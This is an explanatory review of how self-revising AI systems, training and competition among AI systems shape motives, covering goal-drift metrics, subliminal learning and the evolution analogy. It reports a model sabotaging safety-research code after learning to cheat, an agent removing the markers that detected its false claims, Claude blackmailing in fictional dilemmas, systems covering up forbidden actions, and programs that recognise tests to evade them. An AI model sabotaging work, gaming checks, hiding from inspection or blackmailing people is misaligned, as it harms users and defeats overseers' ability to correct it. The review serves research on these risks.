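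An AI system that retrains itself on its own successful work might train itself on cheating. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) tested a similar case by letting a model learn about ways to cheat on coding tests, then training it on tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it misbehaved in other ways too. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. If the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

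In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent that removed the markers affected only its own descendants' code. If the system had also used its highest-scoring runs to retrain the model, the trick could have changed the model's behavior everywhere. So a flaw in the score may matter much more for a system that changes its weights than for one that changes only its program.

A model may also pass on its traits through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any list that didn't fit a strict format and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named owls as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. Misalignment spread through number lists in the same way.

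The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same weights. In that case, even a small step towards imitating the first model's output, on any subject, tends to pull the second model's weights towards the first's. A system that retrains a copy of itself on its own writing could therefore pass on some of its preferences, good or bad, without trying to and without anyone seeing them in the data. A successor that starts from fresh weights would mostly escape this, so it would be less likely to inherit a hidden fault but harder to predict from its predecessor.

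AI systems can also revise models to correct their faults. Anthropic (2026) had AI agents develop methods for reducing ten known alignment failures in a model. The best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the model's general ability. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours, did worse. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't help.

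The results on new tests suggest that the methods did more than teach the model to pass one particular test. But the results still concern only behaviour, and Anthropic limits its conclusion to "well-characterized failures". Somebody had already noticed each of the ten problems and built a way to measure it. This is a serious limit because nobody would have thought to measure a fault like the one in the model with the trigger phrase.

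### Written principles

An AI system can influence its successors' values more openly by editing the written principles that developers use to train them. Several Claude models and many people contributed to one such document, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it, so changing the text does not guarantee that the model will change in the same way.

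In *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?*, Naam (2026) reported an experiment in which AI models edited the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model tested added rules to make itself more honest and to protect people more carefully from harm, and put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that had created it. Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, calls the experiment "surprisingly positive" but also warns about loss of control.

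The experiment resembles the test of whether many copies of a system settle on the same values after reflecting. But these models started with a lot in common. They learned from much of the same human writing, and their developers all trained them to be honest and avoid harm. A model asked to improve a set of principles may write what it has learned people approve of.

Researchers could test whether a model's edits to its principles reflect its own goals by training it to flatter users and then letting it edit those principles. If it judged the edits by its own goals, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would, it should protect flattery or at least leave room for it. If it added the same rules about honesty as every other model, the edits would reflect a general idea of what good principles look like and would be weak evidence of what that model pursues. Researchers could also compare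 the edits a model makes when it believes they will shape its successor with those it makes when it believes they are an exercise.

So Naam's result concerns what models write about how they should behave, not their goals or behaviour directly. It still matters, because a company that used the edited document in training would turn the writing into behaviour, and the resulting model could then edit the document again. If each version gave itself a little more room to refuse, for example, the total change could be large. More room to refuse would protect people if the model refused only harmful requests, but it would also make a model with bad judgement harder to correct.

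In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam argues for a world with many competing AI systems and wants people to use them to check one another. Such checks work best when the systems have different weaknesses. If all the models revise their principles in the same direction for the same reason, they may all approve the same mistake.

### Measuring drift over many revisions

A developer who lets a system revise itself many times needs a way to detect changes in its goals. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) propose a numerical measure of these changes, the Goal Drift Index, in *SAHOO*. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, using 63 tasks each in coding, mathematics and truthful question answering. The model answered a task, the system scored the answer and listed its faults in a new prompt, and the model tried again, for up to 20 cycles.

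After each cycle, the system compared the new answer with the first one in four ways:

Index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

Sahoo and colleagues compared meanings by turning each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is similar for texts on similar subjects. Distribution is how far the recent answers as a group have moved from the early ones. Structure covers features such as length and the use of lists, and vocabulary covers how often each word appears. They set the four weights using a small set of trial runs in which people had marked the answers that had drifted, and treated an index above 0.44 as a warning and a reason to stop.

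Comparing each answer with the first one is a good choice because many small changes in the same direction will add up in the index. Goertzel's metagoal would miss these changes.

| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average index | Broken rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

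A separate check recorded whether each answer broke certain rules, such as not making things up. On the truthfulness tasks, the model broke these rules 170 times, and 91 of those violations were fabrications. Yet the average index for these tasks was only slightly higher than for the others and well below the warning level, so the index barely reflected the problem people would care about most.

The index measures how different two answers look. Suppose the greenhouse manager's advice changes from "water the tomatoes when the soil is dry" to "do not water the tomatoes when the soil is dry". The words and layout are almost the same, and embeddings often place a sentence close to its opposite. If all four measures were 0.02, the index would also be 0.02. If the manager instead expanded the original advice into a long list, the measures might be 0.05 for meaning, 0.3 for distribution, 0.9 for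 structure and 0.4 for vocabulary. The index would then be 0.34, although nothing important had changed. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one also counts as drift.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first answers are already misaligned, the index will measure departures from the wrong standard, and that a system designed to evade the index might succeed. They ran no comparison without the safeguards, so they can't tell how much the safeguards helped. They also give two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the answers settled within 20 cycles.

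A mathematical model in the same paper describes when drift would level off. Suppose each cycle raises quality by μ on average, and that expected drift follows the rule

next drift = L × (current drift + μ).

If L is below 1, drift approaches Lμ/(1 − L). With μ at 0.02, the limit is 0.02 when L is 0.5 and 0.38 when L is 0.95. If L is 1 or more and quality keeps rising, drift grows without limit. A developer who measured L early could forecast the drift many cycles ahead, provided that L stayed the same. But L might change as the system became more capable, and the forecast would miss whatever the index doesn't measure.

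Despite its name, the Goal Drift Index measures changes in behaviour. The experiment changed only the model's prompts, so it tracked the same model through repeated attempts at a task rather than a series of successors. Developers could look for changes in goals across generations by borrowing the method researchers used to discover emergent misalignment. They would ask each new version the same questions about matters the revision was not supposed to affect, and keep those questions out of its training and the score it tries to raise.

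## How natural selection and AI training produce motives

A system has motives of some kind before it first revises itself. The early arguments about goal preservation assumed that a programmer had supplied these motives. The Gödel machine's utility function, for example, is one of its axioms. Under that assumption, anyone who read the code would know the original goal, and the only open question would be how later rewrites affected it.

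A language model's motives result from how training changes its weights. Its developers start with random weights and train the network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. They then train it on example conversations, many of which another model wrote. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever tendencies led to high scores. The developers choose the text, the examples and the scoring, but they don't write goals into the model directly.

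Like AI training, natural selection produced motives that nobody wrote down, so people often use it to predict what motives training will produce. How well this works depends on how alike the two processes are.

### The two processes part by part

| | Natural selection | Training a language model |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Genes, at random | Every weight, in a calculated direction |
| What gets a score | An animal's whole life, by its surviving descendants | Predicted words, then answers and finished tasks |
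| Information from each round | A few bits per generation | An adjustment to every weight after each batch of text |
| Who sets the score | Nobody | The developers |
| Where the result is stored | In genes, which build a brain that then learns | In the weights themselves |

Most random changes to an animal's genes do nothing useful, and selection keeps the few that help. Training doesn't have to wait for a lucky change. After each batch of text, it calculates how the model's error would change if each weight were slightly larger, then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. This method, gradient descent, follows a simple rule:

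new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is the change in error per unit increase in the weight. If the slope is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that, under a few assumptions, evolution follows the same rule in the long run, because any trait is expected to change in the direction that raises fitness. Training just finds the direction of improvement far more efficiently.

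Natural selection gains very little information per generation. If a pair of animals has eight young and two survive to breed, one quarter of the young have been selected, which provides at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Mixing genes through sex can raise this figure, but Yudkowsky and Soares estimate in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* that selection on our ancestors gained only a handful of bits per generation.

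The human genome has about three billion DNA bases at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times as much. The genome contains instructions for growing a brain, not what a person knows or wants, and the brain then does its own learning. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) estimates that a brain updating itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one. When the person dies, that learning is lost, except for what parents and culture pass on.

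In natural selection, genes that led to more copies of themselves became more common, without anyone choosing reproduction as the score. AI developers do choose the score used in training, and they can change it partway through if they dislike the results, much as dog breeders can stop breeding from animals that bite.

### Why selection gave people a taste for sugar

Early humans could not have had the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. They also could not have learned what to eat from how it affected their number of grandchildren, because grandchildren are born decades later. But they could notice sweetness within a second. When most sweet food was ripe fruit or honey, people who liked sweetness ate better and left more descendants, without knowing why.

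Selection therefore produced people with habits that used to lead to reproduction, and those habits persist even when they no longer have that effect. People enjoy sugar-free cola even though they know it contains almost no energy, and couples who use contraception have sex even though they know it won't lead to a child. They aren't mistaken about the facts, so learning more biology wouldn't change what they want.

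A habit in this sense can involve intelligent planning. People have bred sweeter fruit and built refineries to get more sugar. A motive can be a by-product of selection and still be a final goal that someone plans for years to achieve.

Many people want children for their own sake, and this desire comes closer to what natural selection favors, which is passing on genes. But parents also love adopted children who share none of their genes, and on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people would rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. People don't usually wish they felt differently about this. An AI that could edit itself might be less attached to its habits. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that it could, for instance, replace curiosity with an explicit calculation of the value of information.

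The same ambiguity arises in training. Suppose developers train an AI greenhouse manager during hot summers, when opening the vents at noon always raises its score. It might learn to open the vents at noon, or to keep the plants from overheating, or to get a high score. It would behave the same way in all three cases until a cold day, when a manager that had only learned to open the vents would freeze the plants. A manager that wanted a high score would protect them, but might falsify its harvest reports if it could.

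### The argument that training leaves a similar gap

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to end up with motives other than the ones their developers were aiming for. Natural selection and gradient descent both adjust the inside of a system until its outward behaviour scores well, whatever motives produce that behaviour. Differences between motives that score equally well would appear only later, when the system had options that it lacked in training. By then it might understand what its developers had wanted without wanting it too, just as a couple can read about the evolutionary purpose of sex without adopting that purpose as their own.

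This argument relies on a similarity between natural selection and AI training, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about kindness relies on a difference. Our ancestors did better when others saw them as good friends, and genes that made them care about their friends were a simple way to achieve this. Faking it was harder, because a small genome couldn't hold a complete guide to lying, and people needed to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns in a model, so Yudkowsky and Soares think it could produce friendly behaviour without any caring behind it. Even evolution rarely produced anything like human friendship. Male lions, for example, routinely kill other males' cubs.

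They don't think training on human writing solves the problem. A model can learn to predict what a drunk person will say without becoming drunk, and it could likewise learn to predict what a kind person will say without becoming kind.

The argument about kindness is the weaker of the two. Pope replies in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that gradient descent also has a strong bias towards simple solutions, and sees no particular reason why evolution's bias would be stronger. The experiments on emergent misalignment support Pope, since general misbehaviour was a simpler change for the models to learn than an isolated bad habit. So training can change a model's general character as well as add separate patterns, though the resulting character may be bad.

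### Pope's reply

Pope's main objection is that the analogy compares the wrong things. Selection acts on the genome, which sets up how a person learns and what they find rewarding. The closest equivalent in AI is the training code. A person's knowledge and wants are stored mostly in the connections between brain cells, whose equivalent in AI is the model's weights. Gradient descent changes the weights directly, but selection could influence people's wants only by changing how they learn. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport by controlling only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff.

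Evolution built circuits that respond to sugar and fat. When someone eats ice cream, the circuits reward them, and they want more of it. On this view, ice cream is not an example of a mind that turned against its training. Pope's lesson for developers is not to reward AI systems for bad actions.

Pope also objects to treating the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. A prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker are different learners with similar genes but different experiences. Their wants would probably differ more than one person's wants would change after moving from one setting to the other. A trained AI model in a new situation is more like the person who moved, so the comparison with human history makes its behaviour look less stable than it is.

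Another difference is that AI developers can use concepts that a model already has. Natural selection could not attach a reward to the concept of reproductive success because our ancestors had no such concept, whereas a language model has learned a great deal about honesty and kindness from human writing. That writing also contains many examples of people acting on human values, and Pope thinks that a tendency is easier to train into a model when there are more examples of it.

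### Where the analogy holds

Both sides agree that a system doesn't automatically want whatever its training scored it on. Pope thinks that language models predict text without wanting to predict it, just as water runs downhill without wanting to be lower. A contributor to the online discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent* says that evolution is a good example of this, but that other examples would do as well. The two sides disagree about whether the motives a system gets instead will be close to the ones its developers hoped for.

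Pope is right that we can't use the gap between what people want and what helps them reproduce to predict how far an AI's motives will be from its developers' intentions. Developers can inspect what an AI is learning and correct it partway through, which natural selection couldn't do with people. But the AI's motives could still be far from what developers intended, because a system can understand a value without pursuing it, and developers can avoid rewarding bad actions only if they recognize them. Pope acknowledges that avoiding such rewards isn't easy, because the reward often comes from another trained model whose exact preferences nobody knows. In Anthropic's experiment on cheating, the model learned bad behaviour because tricks earned it full marks on the tests.

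Human learning within a lifetime may be a better guide to AI motives than evolution, though Pope doesn't consider it very informative either. Siblings with similar genes and the same parents can grow up to want very different things, so even if AI training closely resembled human learning, much about what an AI would want would remain uncertain.

The evolutionary analogy could also become more accurate as AI takes over AI research. In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner suggested that future systems might do a lot of meta-learning (learning how to learn), for which evolution could be the better comparison. Suppose an AI system repeatedly rewrites its training code, trains a successor from random weights, and keeps the code if the successor scores well. It would select ways of learning, as evolution did, and each successor would form its own motives from scratch. People or the AI could still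 inspect each successor, unless the loop kept only the final score.

### Evidence from training Claude

Experiments on language models can test some of these predictions directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handles a company's email, learns that the employee about to wipe it is having an affair, and could blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, the model took the bad option 22% of the time.

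Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a very similar dilemma and behaved well. They then used examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant never has to act. They measured the training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

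| Training examples | Tokens | Bad option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas and used about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also scored best overall on a broader set of automated checks for misbehaviour, while direct training on the dilemmas did not improve results on those checks. Anthropic had used direct training on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never chose blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

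Claude had rewritten each answer in the advice conversations to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the model took the bad option 19% of the time, so advice conversations alone were not enough. The quality of the reasoning in the conversations apparently mattered more than their subject.

Direct training on the dilemmas seems to have produced something like the taste for sugar, a habit that worked in the conditions that shaped it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good motives. The success of the advice supports Pope, because it suggests developers can build on ethical concepts a model already has. But the tests measured only behaviour, so they can't rule out that the model learned a broader habit of sounding ethical.

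The likely cause of the blackmail doesn't fit either side's account very well. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that rewards in training were mostly not the cause. Claude's safety training was largely ordinary chat, so when Claude had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned from predicting text. It treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. It also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, avoiding rewards for bad actions wouldn't have prevented the blackmail. But the behaviour wasn't alien either, since the model had probably learned it from human science fiction.

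### How far alignment training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what models expect an AI to be like. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, which were not specifically about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that stage used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents.

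OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. Training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. The two companies used different models and documents, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

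Other methods have had some success in unfamiliar situations. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes evidence that training models to reason through a written safety policy before they answer helps with safety problems unlike those in training. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) found that training a model on answers that followed a set of ethical principles made it safer even in a category of harm missing from the examples. But the ranking of different ethical outlooks could change as the tests became less like the training, so a developer who chose the outlook with the best score on familiar tests could choose the wrong one for unfamiliar situations.

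Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, now works partly on finding the causes of misbehaviour and anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported in December that Claude and other AI systems had used cyber exploits against real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Good results on tests like those from May don't guarantee good behaviour in real use. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

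Checking why a model behaves well may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. If a model's good behaviour depends on reasoning that nobody can read, observers are less likely to be able to tell a general concern for people from a habit of passing tests.

Researchers could rely less on analogies if they could measure which motives training favours. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several models and training methods. If developers found that lying was spreading because one group of tasks rewarded it, for example, they could change those tasks.

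As in the experiment with owls, a model may also acquire traits from the model that wrote its training examples. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a fictional dilemma. Filtering out examples that showed unwanted behaviour often worked surprisingly poorly. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed both the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did not. Engels and Nanda don't yet know which features of the answers pass these traits on.

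Pope is optimistic about training in general, but he considers it risky for AI systems to keep refining their own training data. Training a model to take an action usually makes it more likely to take similar actions in similar circumstances, so the immediate effect of new data is fairly predictable. The longer-term effects are harder to foresee when each model learns from the previous model's output, and Pope warns that repeating this process could move AI systems away from values compatible with human ones.

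## Whether competition among AI systems would recreate evolved drives

Pope warns about models that learn from one another's output. A population of AI systems could also undergo natural selection if some kinds of system spread while others disappeared. Those systems would then have their own evolutionary history, and perhaps some of the drives that animals evolved.

### The conditions for natural selection

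In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, offspring must tend to resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others. The conditions don't require genes or living things, so computer programs can meet them.

Suppose many growers use versions of the greenhouse manager, adjust them and pass them on. Some versions store their records in a format that no other program can read, and versions derived from them do the same. Growers put off replacing such a manager because they would lose their records, so it stays in use longer and more people copy it. The format becomes more common with each generation, although none of the managers wants to survive.

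The format must also help cause the extra copies. If growers copied one version for its excellent watering, and it happened to use the unreadable format, the format would spread by luck.

### Market competition as natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that AI development already meets these conditions. Many different systems exist, and developers base new ones on old ones, reusing designs and data that worked before even when they train a model from scratch. Cheaper or more accurate systems replace the others. Since the conditions are easy to meet, Hendrycks thinks the main question is how strong the selection will be. He expects it to be strong if many varied systems change quickly and their owners compete hard.

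The argument's other premise is that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others. The system doesn't have to intend to be selfish. For example, one company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent can do everything the first one can and a few things more, so it will sometimes earn more money, and other companies will copy it. An agent that is hard to switch off, or that only seems useful, can spread in the same way. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful developers will build the agents that spread.

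The argument from selection, unlike the argument from instrumental reasons, doesn't require an agent to foresee that being switched off would hinder its goals. The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers it the more serious of the two in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He points out that selection has certainly produced selfish and aggressive creatures, while the instrumental argument depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

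However, selection would not necessarily give each AI system a wish to survive. A worker bee dies when it stings an intruder, but its sting protects relatives that share its genes. Hendrycks notes that a selfish agent might likewise sacrifice itself for others like it. An AI system with thousands of identical copies could evolve to give up any one of them readily, so we should not expect it to have a strong fear of its own death.

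### The comparison with domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", which places evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals are copied and how much their success depends on their own features instead of luck. A population can be a textbook case of natural selection on some dimensions and a marginal case on others.

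AI development is a marginal case of evolution by natural selection in several ways. Companies borrow ideas from rivals, so a model may inherit features from many sources besides its predecessor. Engineers also make large, planned changes, whereas biological evolution mostly works through small, unplanned ones. Most importantly, people choose which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control.

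The traits of a domesticated animal or AI system depend on what its breeders want. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, which is as ruthless as anything in nature, but the result was meek and obedient animals. Breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed lethal AI systems, so a domesticated system isn't necessarily safe.

Hendrycks anticipated this objection. He argued that breeders who face competition can't choose freely, because they have to select whatever keeps them competitive. He therefore saw little point in distinguishing artificial from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators punish them.

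The comparison with airlines works best when the people who choose an AI system can see its faults and suffer from them. A plane crash is hard to hide, and it harms the airline's own customers. But an agent that cheats its owner's competitors harms other people and makes money for its owner, who may choose not to find out how. Competition could spread that kind of agent even while people control all the copying. Such an agent would be selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but it might have no drive to survive, since its owner rewards it for making money and can replace it when something better appears.

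### Ecosystem selection and the digital world Tierra

In the abstract of an April 2026 *PNAS* paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish two scenarios for selection among AI systems. In breeder selection, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In ecosystem selection, variants spread by themselves in an open environment, and the environment determines which succeed. The researchers warn that ecosystem selection reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

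One example is Tierra, a digital world built by the ecologist Thomas Ray. Ray (1991) started with hand-written programs that could already copy themselves. They competed for processor time and computer memory, which served as their energy and raw material, and random changes produced new variants. According to Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, the ancestor was 80 instructions long, while the shortest descendant had only 22 and could reproduce almost six times as fast.

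Some programs also came to exploit others. Ray's *parasites* (1996) describes programs that lost almost half their code, including part of what they needed to reproduce, and ran the missing part from a neighbour's code. They copied themselves almost twice as fast as their hosts because they had only about half as much to copy. Hosts immune to parasites appeared, and so did "hyper-parasites". Ray (1995) explains that when a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the code replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

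Nobody had programmed the theft in Tierra, so it is good evidence that open competition can produce selfish behaviour without intelligence or training on human examples. It is much weaker evidence about motives, because a parasite a few dozen instructions long doesn't want anything. An AI agent, by contrast, may already pursue goals and make plans. If its copies inherited slightly different goals, selection could favour the goals that led to more copying. As with people's taste for sugar, these goals need not include a wish to be copied.

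### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry published a comment in *PNAS* in July, condensed from an essay that quotes the April paper at length. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered him in *Reply to Boudry*. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is.

One dispute is about open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and share again. In April, Müller and colleagues argued that when users, hobbyists and competitors all do this, the process looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of uncoordinated breeders. He adds that breeders with different tastes select for different traits, which makes a single selfish type less likely.

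Data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, support parts of both positions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on the site. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only two of its 18 direct offspring had offspring of their own, so some variants leave more copies than others. Models in the same family also resembled one another more than randomly chosen models did.

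However, two models adapted from the same parent were, on average, more like each other than like the parent. If developers had made random changes, the siblings should have differed more from each other than from their parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that the changes are fast and directional. Models tend to go from supporting many languages to supporting only English, for example, and their documentation gets shorter. So thousands of developers working separately can push models in the same direction if they want similar things. But these trends reflect what people find convenient, as we would expect from domestication. They also come from the models' published descriptions, which reveal little about how the models behave.

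Müller and colleagues had also pointed out that later selectors can undo the work of earlier ones. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at hacking. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, but he attributes the harm to human purposes, as when a company designs cigarettes to be addictive. That difference is useful for predicting an AI system's motives, because the breeders' aims are evidence of what they will select for. They may still get something else if they measure success badly.

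The two sides also disagree about breeding for intelligence. Farmers bred animals for traits, such as milk or fur, that didn't make them harder to control. AI companies select for cognitive ability. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that this makes AI systems better able and more likely to deceive people and escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any person at chess without becoming harder to control.

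Chess programs are a poor test, because they have no information about the people who run them and can't affect anything outside the game. An AI agent may have a lot of information about its developers and access to their computers. Still, Boudry is right that ability alone doesn't supply a motive to escape, and selecting for intelligence isn't the same as selecting for a desire to be free. But greater intelligence would make a system that had such a motive more dangerous, and would help a system identify instrumental reasons to escape.

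The Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that rewrites its own program, is a simpler case. Müller and colleagues thought it brought AI development closer to ecosystem selection. Boudry calls it breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He is right by the April paper's own definition, since the agents could not change how the system chose parents. But one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect its false claims, which shows that automated breeding can reward behavior the breeders don't want.

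The July reply puts more weight on the limits of testing. Developers have to judge a complex system by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a fault appears once in a million tasks, a trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Boudry points out in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years, knowing nothing about genes. But a breeder's worst mistakes, such as a potato variety that turned out to be poisonous, couldn't copy themselves onto other farms.

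Müller and colleagues argue that an AI system that deceives people gains leverage over them, which might help it gain the ability to reproduce by itself. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate deceptive people. A moth's false eyes deceive birds in a fuller sense, since the genes for them spread when the trick works, whereas a deployed model's future copies usually don't depend on whether it fools anyone. But if a model hides a fault during testing and its developers release it as a result, they may also base the next model on it. The deception would then have helped the fault to spread, whether or not the model had any interest in the outcome.

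### How selection spreads a trait, and how control can fail

The managers with unreadable records show how much depends on detection. Suppose that 1% of managers have this trait, and that they leave 10% more copies per generation than the others. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers is then multiplied by 1.1 each generation:

ratio after n generations = starting ratio × 1.1ⁿ

The ratio of carriers to non-carriers starts at 1 to 99 and has to reach 99 to 1, which is 9,801 times as high, for carriers to make up 99% of the population. With a 10% advantage per generation, that takes 97 generations. If breeders find and remove half of the carriers each generation before anyone copies them, the ratio is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 instead, and the trait dwindles. Removing just over 9% of carriers per generation would be enough to cancel the advantage.

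The result changes if the trait helps its carriers avoid detection. For example, a manager might keep readable records whenever it recognizes a test, so that breeders catch only 5% of carriers. The ratio is then multiplied by 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045, so the trait spreads again, but more slowly.

| What breeders do | Ratio multiplied by | Result, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Remove no carriers | 1.1 | 99% after 97 generations |
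| Remove half of the carriers | 0.55 | About 1 in 39,000 after 10 generations |
| Remove only 5%, because carriers hide | 1.045 | 99% after 209 generations |

Inspections also favour hiding. Suppose the population starts with 1,000 easily detected carriers for every one that hides, and both kinds would spread equally fast without inspections. If breeders catch half of the first kind and 5% of the second, the hidden kind gains on the other by a factor of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 per generation and outnumbers it after 11 generations. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria but leave the resistant ones to multiply.

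*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes an experiment in which the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed constant at first, then began to rise. The programs had evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test.

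Ofria made the test inputs match those in the normal environment, but this only partly solved the problem. Certain tasks sped up a program's copying, and programs evolved that performed these tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking how fast each line of programs copied itself in the normal environment and deleting any program that was about to outpace its ancestors.

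Boudry and Friederich doubt that deception would build up over many generations of AI systems without their designers noticing and selecting against it. In Ofria's experiment, deception did build up, but he noticed it because he could measure the copying speed he was trying to control. AI developers could do the same only for traits they know how to measure outside their tests.

How quickly this could happen depends on the length of a generation. If a company released a new model every six months, 97 generations would take about 48 years, and people would have many chances to intervene. If agents copied themselves every hour, 97 generations would take about four days.

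Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AI systems would direct their own evolution rather than leave it to blind competition. This might also limit selection. An agent that wanted its goals pursued after it copied itself, for example, would try to give every copy the same goals, leaving less variation for selection to act on. But if several such agents had different goals, those whose goals led them to make the most copies could still crowd out the rest.

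### Which conditions hold in 2026

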